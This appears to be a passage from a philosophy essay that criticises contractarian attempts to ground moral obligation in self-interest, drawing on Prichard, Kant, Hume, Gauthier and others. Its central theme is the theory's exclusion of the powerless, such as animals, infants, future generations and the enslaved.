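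The example does not settle what would be true if decency were always in one's interest, since killing the cousin would then be a bad plan. But according to Hurka, Prichard returned to the subject in "Duty and Interest" (1929) and argued that self-interest would be the wrong explanation even then. If the trader has a duty to pay the carter only because paying benefits the trader, then his real duty is to benefit himself, and paying is merely a means. Prichard concluded that the attempt to justify the duty had destroyed it. Hurka thinks the objection holds without this conclusion, which assumes that the reason for a duty is always part of what the duty is. The trader owes the money because he promised it and the carter hauled the grain, so his future profits are the wrong explanation of the debt, even if they are certain.

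Hurka admits that this objection rests on an intuition. He adds that the principle of satisfying one's own desires rests on one too, so a defender of self-interest cannot claim to avoid unproved assumptions.

Kant's honest shopkeeper often appears alongside Prichard's objection, but he illustrates a different point. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a prudent shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as cheaply as anyone else. Kant says this honest service gives us no reason to think that the shopkeeper acts from duty or on principles of honesty, because his own advantage required it. But Kant doesn't deny that the shopkeeper does what duty requires. Prichard similarly says that someone who pays his bills for fear of the county court has done what he ought, though not *as* he ought. So a defender of premise 3 can agree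 with everything Kant says about the shopkeeper. The example shows that self-interest is an unimpressive motive for honesty, but it leaves open whether self-interest could ground a duty to be honest.

Kant comes closer to Prichard's point a few pages later, when he imagines a man in difficulties who wonders whether to make a promise he does not intend to keep. The man might decide against it because people would stop trusting him, which could leave him worse off than he is now. Kant thinks that being truthful for this reason is entirely different from being truthful from duty. The prudent man has to consider the consequences of the lie before he knows what to do, and abandoning his rule can sometimes be very advantageous, whereas the dutiful man only needs to see that it is a lie. Even if lying never benefited the liar, the two men would have different reasons for telling the truth.

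On the usual reading of Aristotle, acting virtuously is part of what makes a person's own life go well, so a person who relieves someone's pain benefits too, in a much nobler way than the merchant does. Hurka thinks this richer idea of self-interest still gives the wrong explanation, because the ultimate reason for relieving the pain should be that the other person's life goes better. He illustrates the problem with Aristotle's suggestion that it may be nobler to let a friend do a fine deed than to do it oneself. If two friends on a riverbank both believed this, each would offer the other the chance to rescue a drowning person instead of going in.

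Prichard went too far in the opposite direction. He denied that anyone has a duty to pursue their own happiness. Hurka credits A. C. Ewing and Michael Stocker with noticing that, if only duties count, this view would require a person to choose 9 units of pleasure for others over 1,000 for herself, which is absurd. Hurka suggests adding a moral permission to pursue one's own pleasure, which can outweigh a duty to others when the amounts are close. If he is right, self-interest limits what people owe one another but isn't the reason they owe it.

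### The man in the alley

A bored egoist goes out one night looking for fun. He finds a homeless man asleep in an alley, beats him up and gets away with it. Most people would say he has done something terrible to the man. A contractarian like Gauthier has to explain what mistake an attacker who cares only about himself has made.

Roughly, the explanation is that the homeless man does not want to be beaten, so in a bargain about how people should live together he would insist on a rule against it. The attacker would benefit from a place in such a bargain. Others would refuse him one if they knew he was the sort of person who would break the rule, so he would do better as the sort of person who keeps it. The victim's pain matters here only because it explains what terms he would demand. The explanation ultimately rests on the attacker's own prospects, so his mistake resembles a bad investment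 or a failure to save for retirement. Even this assumes that the bargain covers the homeless man, who has very little to offer.

Philosophers call this a *wrong kind of reason*. The beating should be wrong ultimately because of something about the man who was beaten, but the contractarian's ultimate reason concerns the man who beat him. Nicholas Southwood makes a general objection of this sort. In a review of Southwood's *Contractualism and the Foundations of Morality*, Bocchiola (2015) quotes his charge that Hobbesian theories give an "implausibly personal and partial characterization of the moral point of view". The parties judge moral rules by what the rules will do for them, given their own circumstances, whereas someone who takes up a moral point of view is supposed to set that question aside, at least for a while. Southwood instead argues that morality depends on the common code people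 would agree to live by if they deliberated perfectly.

The contractarian's explanation fits badly with guilt. If the attacker later feels guilty, he will think about the man's broken ribs, whereas if he thinks about the opportunities he has lost, he feels something closer to regret. Prichard observes that people would call hurting oneself for no reason foolish but not wrong. An account that reduces wrongdoing to a loss for the wrongdoer has difficulty separating the two.

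Blame raises a similar difficulty. When a patient refuses chemotherapy and goes to a homeopath, his friends may be frightened for him or exasperated with him, but they don't usually feel the anger they would feel towards the man in the alley. A contractarian could say that they are angry with the attacker because he is dangerous to them as well. That explains why they want him locked up, but not why they blame him, since they might also want to isolate a man with a deadly infection and would not blame him for being ill.

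The victim's complaint may be the hardest thing for this account to explain. The duty not to beat the homeless man is owed to him, so he can say that the attacker wronged *him*. If the duty rests entirely on the attacker's own losses, it is unclear why the victim has a better complaint than anyone else concerned about those losses, such as the attacker's bank manager. The account also gives the attacker the same type of reason to treat a trading company well, since a company can withdraw its business and sue even though it feels no pain. There are good reasons not to cheat a company, but they seem different in kind from the reasons to leave a sleeping man alone.

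Every moral theory has some trouble here, not only contractarianism. If someone asks why he should not do what is wrong, answering that it is wrong is uninformative, but citing something else may give him the wrong kind of reason. Scanlon tries to avoid both problems by saying that wrong acts break principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this idea with Kant's view that people are never mere means. Hurka thinks the trouble extends to Rawls, because the people behind Rawls's veil each try to advance their own conception of the good. If he is right, a critic who uses this objection against Hobbes must also be prepared to give up several theories that are more popular than Hobbes's.

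### What happens as the victim grows weaker

A further objection, the *dependence test*, concerns what happens to the obligation when the victim loses power. Suppose the brothers of the trader's regular customer emigrate, the magistrate takes no interest in her, and she decides to leave town herself. The trader, who once stood to lose 14 coins by cheating her, now stands to lose nothing, but the fraud is the same, since she still pays for dry grain and takes home damp grain. Many people would think even worse of him for cheating her now that she can do nothing about it.

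The test depends on the principle that if one thing is the sole ground of another, the second cannot exist without the first. The trader's prudential reason to be honest disappears as the customer loses her power to help or hurt him, but his obligation to be honest remains. The prudential reason therefore cannot be the sole ground of the obligation.

This objection has some force even in a world where decency is always in a person's interest. Suppose a trader could gain 10 coins by fraud, but would then lose 60 if his victim were the magistrate's wife and 11 if she were a lone traveller. He has sufficient reason to be honest with both women. But if his losses make honesty a duty, he seems to have a much stronger duty to the magistrate's wife. A contractarian could reply that the duty is equally strong whenever decency is in a person's interest, however small the margin. Then the trader owes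 both women the same, but his duty to the traveller depends on a single coin, and he would owe her nothing if cheating her cost him 9 coins instead of 11.

Kant and Prichard both reject this sort of dependence. Kant says that the ground of an obligation cannot lie in a person's circumstances, and the customer's having two strong brothers is a circumstance. Prichard thinks that some duties require a special history, as a debt requires a past promise, but that the duty not to hurt another person's feelings requires only that both parties are human beings in the same world. On either view, the trader would owe the customer the same if her family moved.

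The trader's duty might rest both on his need for customers and on the harm that fraud does to them, so the test does not show that self-interest never grounds an obligation. But a defender of the four premises cannot appeal to both grounds, because premise 1 excludes the harm to customers. He can instead say that the trader owes nothing to a customer who has lost all her power. That position is consistent, but it implies that one of people's firmest moral beliefs is false, and it is doubtful that the four premises are certain enough to justify rejecting it.

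### Whether anything else could bind the attacker

Defenders of the self-interest account have a forceful reply. The critics want the attacker's reason to come from the homeless man's pain, but the attacker does not care about that pain. If they tell him he is acting wrongly, he may agree that people call it wrong and carry on. Unless some reasons apply to people whatever they care about, and many philosophers find such reasons mysterious, an argument can persuade him only by appealing to something he already wants. He wants only his own advantage, so it is unreasonable to complain that the argument appeals to it.

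The reply can go further, because Gauthier's account captures how doing the right thing often feels like paying taxes. People would rather keep the money, but they can see why it makes sense for everyone to pay.

The reply is weak because it uses "bind" in two senses. A law against burglary binds a burglar who has no respect for it, because it applies to him and others can hold him to it, whether or not it motivates him. If moral obligations bind people in this sense, the attacker's indifference does not show that he is free of them. To deny this, the sceptic has to assume that nothing can give a person a reason unless it serves something he wants. That assumption is close to premise 1, which the critics have already said they find less certain than the wrongness of the beating.

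Self-interest does not bind this attacker much better than compassion does, because by assumption he got away with the beating and lost nothing. Constrained maximisation is meant to show that even such people have reason to restrain themselves, but it depends on Gauthier's doubtful inference that if a disposition is rational, so is acting on it. A sceptic who insists that only self-interest can bind him may have to admit that the attacker was under no obligation that night.

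The sceptic could accept this result, but it would not save premise 3. Hurka reports Prichard's view that people who justify duty by self-interest are implicitly denying that there is any right and wrong in the moral sense, and leaving only acts that serve our purposes and acts that do not. If the sceptic agrees, he should say that there are prudential reasons but no moral obligations, which is different from saying that prudential reasons ground obligations. He can keep the word "obligation" in the contractarians' prudential sense, but then he has not explained why people may blame someone who fails to meet one.

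### Interest outside the practice, obligation inside it

A better reply accepts much of what the critics say. Suppose the town's traders adopt a standard bushel because they all do more business when customers know what they are buying. A customer who gets short measure complains that she paid for a bushel and didn't get one, without mentioning the traders' interests. But the town has a standard bushel because nearly everyone gains from it. On this *two-level* view, self-interest justifies the practice, and the practice supplies the obligations and the motives. Prichard is right that the trader's profits are a bad answer to why he owes this customer more grain, but they may be a good answer to why the town has a standard bushel.

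On at least one reading, Hobbes gives this view some support. Abizadeh argues in *Hobbes and the Two Faces of Ethics* that Hobbes separates prudential reasons, which concern the means of staying alive, from obligations of justice, which come from contracts and make people accountable to one another. A person has a prudential reason to enter the contract. Once he has entered it, the other parties can hold him to account for breaking it, which nobody can do for a merely foolish choice.

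Hume is more explicit. In the *Treatise* he separates the question of why people established rules of justice from the question of why they regard keeping those rules as virtuous. He answers the first with self-interest and the second with sympathy, a tendency to share other people's feelings. People disapprove of a fraud that does not affect them because they share the distress of those it harms. So a bystander who condemns the trader is thinking about the customer, as the critics say he should be. Kant would object that sympathy, like a love of honour, gives an action no moral worth, but that is a severe standard, and many people would prefer to buy from a trader who likes his customers.

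Gauthier also expects people who cooperate on fair terms to come to take an interest in one another, especially in activities such as playing in an orchestra, which nobody can do alone. His rules must make sense to people who have no such interest, but they also apply to those who have it. Morris (1988), in *The Relation between Self-Interest and Justice in Contractarian Ethics*, explains why a contractarian might begin with selfish people even though he knows that real people are not like that. To judge whether justice is worth having, one must leave out the preferences that justice itself has produced, such as the concern for one another that people learn by living under just rules. Morris compares this with an old argument about consumer choice, that happy customers do not prove much about a product if the manufacturer created the demand for it. The assumption of self-interest therefore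 belongs in the assessment of justice, and Morris thinks that people who live under just rules can, and often should, take an interest in one another.

The two-level view deals well with the man in the alley, provided he belongs to the practice. The attacker can feel guilty about the broken ribs, because the practice has taught him to care about other people's injuries. Others can blame him for breaking a rule they have kept for his benefit. The victim has a complaint, because the rule gives him a claim against being beaten. None of them has to think about the attacker's long-term prospects.

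The two-level theory deals less well with Prichard's question. The trader can grant that he owes the customer a full bushel under the rules of the market and still ask why he ought to follow those rules today, when breaking them would benefit him. If the answer is that the practice serves his interests, it will make him want to follow the rules only when that is true. If the answer is that he simply ought to, the account no longer rests on self-interest alone. A two-level theorist could say that the question has no further answer, and that people raised in the practice don't need one. Prichard could hardly object in principle, since he also thought that questions about why we should do our duty eventually have no answer. But he would say that the theorist has stopped deriving the duty from self-interest.

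In *Justice & its motives*, Weithman (2021) finds a similar problem in Peter Vanderschraaf's *Strategic Justice*, a recent theory of justice as mutual advantage. Vanderschraaf says that justice consists of conventions that people follow because each sees that doing so is in her interest. His theory adds two conditions. Weithman argues that one is plausible only if there are principles of justice that come before the conventions, and that the other does not explain why people would care about those principles. He worries that Vanderschraaf has gone outside the bounds of mutual advantage, as Vanderschraaf accuses other theorists of doing.

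The two-level view also partly answers the dependence test, since it protects members of a practice who become weak, though not weak beings who were never members. The rule in the market is "full measure for every customer", with no exception for customers whose brothers have emigrated. Someone who loses her power therefore keeps her claim, just as the child in Kant's example gets the same price as everyone else. This improves on calculating what each customer can do to the trader. But if self-interest justifies the practice, it also determines whom the practice covers. The townspeople might do better under a rule that excluded foreigners, if foreigners had nowhere else to buy grain and could not retaliate. A foreigner who got short measure would then have no claim inside the practice, and the members would have no self-interested reason to change it.

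Sympathy may still extend to them. A trader who has learned to feel for his customers might also pity a cheated foreigner or a beaten dog, and act on that pity. But Gauthier, in a passage that Morris quotes, says we can trust our moral affections only if we can show how they would arise from valuing participation in cooperation. Otherwise they are "dysfunctional feelings of which we should be well rid". Pity for a being that can never cooperate seems unlikely to meet this condition. A two-level theorist could accept that the trader's pity for the dog is a good habit that has spread too far. Otherwise he has to admit that the dog's pain gives the trader a reason to help it, whether or not helping serves the trader's interests, and then premise 1 is false.

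## Those who cannot retaliate

A trader who gives short measure to a foreigner loses nothing if she has nowhere else to buy grain and nobody to take her side. Premise 4 implies that he owes her nothing either. Under the restraint condition, mistreating someone pays when g > D + qH. If the victim has no cooperation to withdraw, D is zero, and if neither she nor anyone acting for her can strike back, qH is zero too. What remains is

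g > 0

so any gain is a sufficient prudential reason. With his regular customer, the trader stood to lose more than the 10 coins he would make by selling damp grain as dry. With this one, he has reason to do it for a single coin. It makes no difference whether the fraud costs her 5 coins or leaves her to starve, because the inequality never included her losses, only what she could do about them.

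The trader can cheat the foreigner in front of the whole market, so better detection, the usual remedy for a knave, does not protect her. The ring of Gyges raised a different problem, because a thief who wears it would be in trouble if people found out who he was.

The condition gives no one a reason to mistreat the weak when there is nothing to gain by it (when g is zero). Most people, for example, gain nothing by harming most beetles and leave them alone. The weak are in danger when they have something that others want, such as good land, edible flesh or the strength to do hard work.

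### Creatures that can make no pact

Several philosophers in this tradition foresaw the exclusion and accepted it. An early example is Epicurus, in *Principal Doctrines*, forty short sayings from around 300 BC. He thinks justice is only ever an agreement between particular people in a particular place not to harm one another. Animals that cannot make such agreements are "without either justice or injustice", and so are tribes that "either could not or would not" make them. He does not mention a tribe that wants such an agreement but whose stronger neighbours refuse.

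Epicurus's saying about animals (*Principal Doctrines, 32*) is ambiguous in English. Robert Drew Hicks's translation refers to animals that can make no covenants "with one another", which might mean only that a wolf does a sheep no injustice. Saint-Andre's translation begins "With regard to those animals", and the Greek supports this reading because it includes a phrase meaning "towards these". On that reading, a person who kills an ox does it no injustice either.

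Epicurus also holds that injustice is bad only because the wrongdoer fears the people whose job is to punish him. He says that even a man who has escaped ten thousand times can never be sure of escaping again. This gives the secret cheat a reason not to cheat, but it doesn't protect an ox, because nobody has the job of punishing those who kill oxen. Two other parts of his philosophy make the exclusion less alarming. He advises people to keep their distance from creatures they cannot live with, so far as that is useful, and does not recommend preying on them. He also thinks that a wise person needs very little and can get it without conflict. For someone like that, g will seldom be above zero. The saying about animals has much harsher results for people with larger appetites.

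Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, denies that anyone can make a covenant with "bruit Beasts", because they do not understand speech and so can neither accept a right nor give one up. He then denies, for nearly the same reason, that people can make covenants with God unless God reveals whether he accepts. So this argument is about communication rather than weakness.

It is also a poor argument for excluding animals if the agreement is hypothetical, since a cow would presumably accept a rule against slaughter if she could. But nobody has a self-interested reason to offer her one. Hobbes supplies this part of the case elsewhere, in a passage that Eggers quotes. He admits that a lion or a bear may be stronger than one man but thinks that men in leagues and societies are stronger than any beast.

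Gauthier concludes that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality", a phrase critics often quote. Narveson's two reasons for accepting morality, that other people can attack us and that we all gain by cooperating, also give little ground for obligations to most animals. A farmer is in no danger from his sheep, and he can take their wool and meat without their consent.

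### Hume's weak creatures

Hume excludes the powerless from justice but not from all moral protection. He imagines rational creatures living among human beings, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but we would not owe them justice, and they could own nothing. They would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would limit what we did to them.

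Suppose one of these creatures has planted an orchard that a human neighbour wants. Humanity forbids him to beat the creature or let it go hungry. If he takes the orchard without violence and leaves the creature some apples, he has arguably done all that humanity requires. Taking the orchard from another human being would be theft, even if he left some apples. If he did beat the creature, it is less clear whether it could complain that he had wronged *it*, or only that he had been cruel.

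Hume explains the difference by arguing that rules of justice exist because they are useful, and that they would be useless where one side's power is so secure that using it never causes any inconvenience. But a rule against taking the orchards would be extremely useful to the creatures, and useless only to the people who want the orchards. Hume can ignore this because he thinks a society requires some degree of equality, so the creatures are not part of the public whose good the rules serve. That excludes their interests before usefulness is considered, so anyone who doubts the exclusion will also doubt that the rules would be useless.

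Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that the *Treatise* did not require rough equality, because moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness were enough to make justice necessary. In the *Enquiry*, Hume adds equality in the power to make resentment felt. Hume's creatures are rational, so they can obey orders, give up their possessions and resent having to. Resentment, unlike mere rage, includes the thought that another person has treated one badly, so the creatures already have a complaint and understand it. They fall outside justice because they cannot make anyone sorry for ignoring their complaint.

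Baier also questions whether the exclusion follows. Hume seems to assume that the conventions protect only those who helped make them, but children make no laws and may still have rights under adults' laws. She suggests that, on the most charitable reading, Hume is warning that the powerless cannot *depend* on the conventions of the powerful to protect them. That is much easier to believe, but it concerns how far the strong can be trusted, whereas premise 4 requires that they owe the powerless nothing. A person could accept the warning precisely because he thinks the strong often fail in their duties.

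### Different ways of being powerless

The view is usually said to exclude animals, infants, people with severe cognitive disabilities and future people. These groups are powerless for different reasons, so a remedy for one group's exclusion may not help another.

Animals are often extremely useful, but that gives them little protection if people can take what they want by force. A hen cannot withhold her eggs in protest at her cage. Horses are somewhat better protected. Eggers observes that they seem to distinguish people who treat them well from people who don't, and to behave accordingly, so the relationship continues because both horse and owner gain from it. He thinks we can describe this as a hypothetical agreement even if the horse has no idea of a rule. The owner then has a prudential reason to feed the horse properly, but only while it can work. When it goes lame, he has a prudential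 reason to sell it for meat.

Some animals can also hurt people, but this counts as retaliation only if it depends on how people behave. A wolf that attacks travellers whether or not they have harmed wolves gives nobody a reason to be kind to wolves, and may give people a good reason to shoot one. A dog that bites only those who kick it does retaliate, so on the restraint condition it has a better claim not to be kicked than a dog too gentle to bite. Most people would think the gentle dog's claim is at least as good.

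Infants are as powerless as lambs, but most will grow up. A man who injures a neighbour's two-year-old may meet her again when she is twenty and remembers him, so the risk of retaliation from her is low but not zero. If he kills her, that risk is zero. He therefore has a stronger prudential reason not to maltreat a child who will survive than not to kill one, which is close to the reverse of what nearly everyone believes.

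The contractarians whom Eggers discusses do not fully escape this problem. Hobbes thinks a mother is free to feed or abandon her newborn child where there is no government. A sensible sovereign would probably outlaw abandonment, because a state needs citizens, but nothing obliges him to protect every child. Stemmer thinks the only relevant interest everyone shares is in the next generation being able to take over the old one's duties. This interest supports some protection for small children but no general ban on hurting or killing them. A town with more children than it needs would have no such reason to protect the rest.

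People with the most severe cognitive disabilities may never be able to keep an agreement in return for others keeping it, so the prospect of growing up does not help them. Hobbes says the sovereign's laws should decide whether a child of "some strange and deformed birth" counts as a human being. Most disabled people, however, can make and keep agreements. A grain merchant who cannot walk can bargain, keep his word and take a cheat to court as well as anyone.

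But the requirement of mutual advantage can also exclude people who fully understand the rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the parties must be able to contribute to what society produces, or at least to threaten its stability, because everyone has to benefit from including everyone else. A lucid woman who is paralysed and needs constant nursing might keep every agreement she makes and still need more from the others than she gives them. The encyclopedia says the global poor are also at risk of exclusion, and notes that Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum find such exclusions unacceptable. A healthy man might want protection for people who *become* disabled, since he could be one of them, but that reason does not extend to people born with severe disabilities, because he already knows he is not one of them.

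Future people do not lack reason or strength, and may well be richer, cleverer and better armed than we are. They cannot retaliate because the people who harmed them will be dead before they exist. Suppose a town can save 1,000 coins by dumping its tannery waste in an old mine instead of carting it away, but the waste will poison every well in the valley in 300 years. The victims will be unable to punish the townspeople or refuse to trade with them, so the town can save the money without risking any loss from retaliation.

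Neighbouring generations depend on each other. Old people need the young to nurse them and pay their pensions, so they have a self-interested reason not to ruin the next generation, which will have the same reason not to ruin the one after. For a contractarian, this chain could protect people far in the future in a case like a forest, which every generation has to look after if its children are to have wood. It does not protect them from the waste, because each generation can enjoy the savings and pass the mine on to children who will also be dead before the wells go bad. According to Eggers, Stemmer accepts that contractarian morality does not protect future generations.

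### Big and Little

Infants and animals cannot negotiate, but even people who can are not always safe. Suppose two competent adults, Big and Little, can each either make one happy day for himself or give two happy days to the other. If each helps the other, both get two days instead of one. But Big can also burn Little alive, which would give Big three happy days. Big cares only about himself, so he would rather burn Little than cooperate.

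If the choice arises once, Big burns Little, because three days are better than two. In the restraint condition, g is 3 − 2 = 1, and the right-hand side is zero, because there is no later cooperation to lose and Little cannot retaliate once he is dead. Little's death by fire is not part of the calculation. A smaller gain would also be enough. If Little could give Big only 1.1 happy days and burning Little would bring him 1.2, Big would burn him for the extra tenth of a day.

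Repeated dealings can save Little. Suppose that in every round Little can give Big c happy days, and that once Little is dead Big must live on the one day a round that he makes for himself. Let w again be the weight that Big gives to the next round compared with the present one. Cooperating for ever is worth c/(1 − w), and burning Little now is worth 3 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation is at least as good if c ≥ 3 − 2w, which means

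w ≥ (3 − c)/2

| Happy days Little can give Big each round | How much weight Big must give the next round to spare him |
|---|---|
| 2 | at least 0.5 |
| 1.5 | at least 0.75 |
| 1.1 | at least 0.95 |
| 1 or fewer | no weight below 1 is enough |

Little becomes less safe as he becomes less useful, and once he can offer Big no more than Big could make alone, no amount of patience will protect him. An illness that reduced his contribution from 2 to 1 would leave him just as able to speak, plan, keep promises and suffer, but it would remove Big's prudential reason to let him live.

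Rawls's veil of ignorance would protect Little, who cannot retaliate, because the parties behind it don't know whether they will be Big or Little. Gauthier's parties know who they are, so Big doesn't have that reason to protect Little. A powerful altruist might step in, but Little's life would then depend on somebody else's preferences.

### Groups made weak by force

The example takes Little's weakness as given. But the strong have often created the weakness they went on to exploit, and doing so can be in their interest. Suppose a town could make 100 coins a year by forcing villagers in the hills to work in its quarry. It would lose 40 a year in trade with them and face a 0.4 chance each year of a revolt costing 300. The right-hand side of the inequality is 40 + 0.4 × 300 = 160, so the town does better by leaving the villagers alone. But if it can spend 60 coins on seizing their weapons,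 and this cuts the chance of revolt to 0.05, the right-hand side falls to 40 + 15 = 55. Forced labour then brings in a net 45 coins a year, and the town recovers the 60 coins in sixteen months.

A cautious town council might worry that the raid would start the revolt, or that other villages would become alarmed and form an alliance. It might also discover that free villagers would earn the town more by trading than by cutting stone under guard. These are good objections and may often be decisive. But they concern only what benefits the town, and if the council answers them, the villagers have no other ground for complaint under the self-interest account. On that account, even the raid that made their later treatment possible was not wrong, because it also benefited the town.

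Hume mentions the treatment of colonised peoples right after describing his weak creatures. The "great superiority" of Europeans over the Indians, he writes, "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" with them as we are with animals, and so to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The word "imagine" suggests that this was a mistake. The colonised peoples could trade, make treaties and fight, so they were not a species incapable of all resistance. Hume can therefore criticise the colonists both for injustice towards people who were owed justice and for an inhumanity that would have been wrong towards any creature. But his charge of injustice depends on how much power the victims had. The more thoroughly an army defeated them, the closer they came to the position of his weak creatures, and the weaker his grounds for calling what the army did next unjust.

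Hume then turns to women, whom men in many nations reduce to a similar slavery and bar from owning property. He thinks men acting together always have the physical strength to keep this up, but that women can usually "break the confederacy" by their persuasiveness and charm, and so come to share in the rights of society. Baier thinks Hume had relations between men and women in mind throughout the passage, and that they led him to add the condition of equality. The *Treatise* had defended special duties of chastity for women as a way for men to know which children were theirs. A natural next question was whether women had been parties to the conventions that imposed those duties, or whether men had made the rules for themselves.

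Hume's account of how women escape subjection is uncomfortable, even if he meant it as a compliment. In terms of the restraint condition, a woman gains rights when some man wants affection or company from her that he cannot get by force, which raises D. That leaves a woman whom no man finds charming with a weaker claim to her own property. Hume's word "confederacy" is more useful because it describes the source of men's power. Few men could subjugate half of humanity alone, but they can do it together as long as they stay loyal to one another.

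Pateman's contract among men and Mills's contract among whites are confederacies of much the same kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both writers treat these contracts as historical rather than hypothetical. If they are right about how these contracts work, a defender of the four premises has an especially awkward problem.

Slave-owners might agree to return one another's runaways and never to teach a slave to read. Each owner gains more if all of them keep these rules than if none do. Each needs the others' help, and they can punish him if he breaks the rules. Premises 1 to 3 then imply that an owner who hides a runaway has broken a *moral obligation* to the other owners. So on the self-interest account, the runaway has no protection and the man who helps her does wrong. The usual reply is that it is irrational to exclude people who could cooperate, but this fails if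 the owners' position is like that of the town with its quarry.

### The Lockean proviso

To prevent people from bargaining from whatever position they have seized, Gauthier proposes the *Lockean proviso*, a rule named after John Locke that applies before any bargaining begins. It forbids making other people worse off "except where this is necessary to avoid worsening one's own position" (quoted in Lehning 1990, *Right Constraints?*). I make you worse off if I leave you with less than you could have expected had I not existed, a benchmark called the *no-interaction baseline*. A man who walks past a drowning stranger has not made her worse off, because she would have drowned without him. He breaks the proviso if he pushes her in to get her purse. But the proviso may allow him to take the last plank from a shipwreck, even if she drowns, because he would otherwise drown.

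The proviso matters because it changes the *disagreement point*, which is what each party would get if bargaining failed. Suppose Big and Little are stranded on an island where fruit worth 10 grows wild. Big is faster and takes all of it. He also beats Little until Little plants a garden worth 5, and he takes that too. Big then offers to stop the beatings if Little keeps gardening. Both would be better off than they were with the beatings, so this looks like a bargain for mutual advantage.

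Under the proviso, this is not a fair starting point. If Little had never existed, Big would have had only his fruit, since he cannot garden. By beating Little, Big raised himself from 10 to 15 at Little's expense. The bargaining therefore has to start from a position without the beatings, and Little can hold out for a share of what he grows. This improves on bargaining from threats and rules out slavery in a simple case like this one.

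Some of the proviso's other results are strange. Big seems to be allowed to seize all the fruit, because this gives him only the 10 he would have had alone, and he may worsen Little's position to avoid worsening his own. Now suppose trampling harms the island's plants, so that with only one person there it would have produced fruit worth 20. Even if Big takes all the fruit, he is 10 below his baseline. If he beats Little into gardening, he reaches 15, still less than 20, so he is arguably only limiting his own losses. The proviso would then seem to permit the beatings, even though Little has done nothing except be on the island.

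The same test applies between peoples of unequal power. It rules out conquest for slaves or gold, since the conquerors would have had neither if the conquered people had not existed. But Gauthier's principle allows a more powerful people to take over land that another people uses, if the losers end up materially no worse off, and he sometimes writes as if they would gain by it. A people that lost its hunting grounds and received food and blankets of equal value would then have no complaint, even if it would never have agreed to the exchange. Most people would think its refusal should count for something. A defender of the principle cannot simply appeal to treaties either, because in Canada, for example, the treaties by which native peoples ceded land covered only part of the country.

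Gauthier must also explain why a self-interested conqueror would accept the proviso. His best argument, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people will reliably keep an agreement only if nobody coerced them into the position from which they made it. If Little promised to garden only to stop the beatings, he has no reason to go on gardening once Big has thrown away his stick. Big must therefore either keep the stick or offer terms that Little would have accepted without it.

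Big may keep the stick. If the garden is worth 5 to him and the beatings take time and trouble worth 1, coercion leaves him with 4, whereas an even split would give him 2.5. He has a prudential reason to respect the proviso only if coercion would take more than 2.5 in time and trouble, and the weaker Little is, the less it will take. Little could resolve never to accept an offer based on the beatings, and hope that Big would give in. But Big could equally resolve never to accept anything else, and he has the fruit. So Gauthier's argument protects people who can make coercion burdensome, but not the weaker people who most need the proviso.

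Hobbes also starts from self-interest but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about coerced agreements. He thinks that in the state of nature, a prisoner who promises a ransom for his life must pay it, and a weaker prince who makes a bad peace with a stronger one out of fear must keep it unless a new and just cause for fear arises. The prisoner got his life in exchange, and Hobbes does not think the threat against him cancels the debt. Gauthier's rule is much more attractive, but its attraction seems to come from the belief that people should not profit from violence. Big does not share that belief, and his interests do not require him to adopt it.

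### The case for accepting the exclusion

A defender can grant all of this and reply that it is less terrible than it sounds, because it is a claim only about justice, not about everything people should do. Someone can feed a stray dog, send money for famine relief or nurse a disabled brother without thinking that anybody was entitled to demand it. Ordinary speech partly reflects this distinction, since people are more likely to call a man who starves his horse cruel than unjust. Other theories have similar limits. Scanlon intends his contract theory to cover only part of morality, and Peter Carruthers, for reasons that do not depend on power, denies that animals have moral standing.

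The defender can also say that a theory that relies on compassion will not persuade people who feel none, and they are the people it was designed to persuade. On this view, Gauthier was right to admit whom his argument left out instead of inventing a reason to include them.

*David Gauthiers kontraktualistische Moralbegründung*, a critique of Gauthier's theory, is fairly sympathetic on this point. It argues that contractarians can repair some weaknesses, such as Gauthier's optimism about how well people can read one another's characters, but cannot avoid all of the unwelcome implications about issues such as slavery and the protection of animals. Whether to accept those implications, it says, depends on whether reason is only a means of getting what one wants, and on how morality is related to reason. That is fair, but someone who is surer that slaves have a claim against their owners than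 that reason is only such a means can treat the implication about slavery as evidence against that view of reason.

A defender of the four premises has more trouble appealing to sympathy than Hume did, because Hume thought that the laws of humanity *bind* us. If interests are narrow, as the premises require, another creature's pain gives nobody a reason to be gentle. If interests include whatever a person cares about, that pain gives a reason only to people who already care. Either way, a master without compassion has no reason to treat his slaves gently, and by premise 4 he has no duty to. So the exclusion permits people to be kind but does not require it.

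Even a kind master may sell a slave's children when he falls into debt, and however sorry he is, the mother will have no claim against him. Compassion is also not very dependable when the weak have nothing else to rely on. In Hume's own example, Europeans who felt strong enough to ignore justice in dealing with the peoples they colonised abandoned both justice and humanity.

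## Protecting the weak through the interests of the strong

The restraint condition can still protect people who cannot retaliate, because it counts harm imposed by anyone acting for the victim, such as an infant's father. Several philosophers have tried to build on this by keeping self-interest as the base of morality and looking for something the strong would lose by mistreating the weak. That might be the cooperation of people who love the weak, protection if the strong become weak themselves, or good standing under a convention that everyone else keeps.

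### Bargaining on someone else's behalf

A landlord can save 10 coins by leaving a hole in a severely disabled tenant's roof. The tenant cannot complain, move out or go to court. If nobody else minds, the landlord has a sufficient prudential reason to leave the hole. But the tenant's sister keeps the landlord's accounts, and she would resign if she found her brother lying in the rain. Replacing her would cost 12 coins, so the landlord is better off mending the roof, although he cares about neither of them.

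The landlord acts from narrow self-interest, but the sister would give up her job for her brother's sake. Gauthier's bargainers take no interest in one another's interests, so none of them is like her. Contractarians who want to include her among the bargainers have to drop that assumption for at least some of them.

Cohen has defended this approach since 2007, mainly on behalf of animals. *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts* (Cohen 2008) adapts Morris's distinction between primary and secondary moral standing. Beings have primary standing if they can agree to restrain themselves in return for others' restraint. Infants and many animals can have secondary standing if people with primary standing care about them and insist on rules that protect them.

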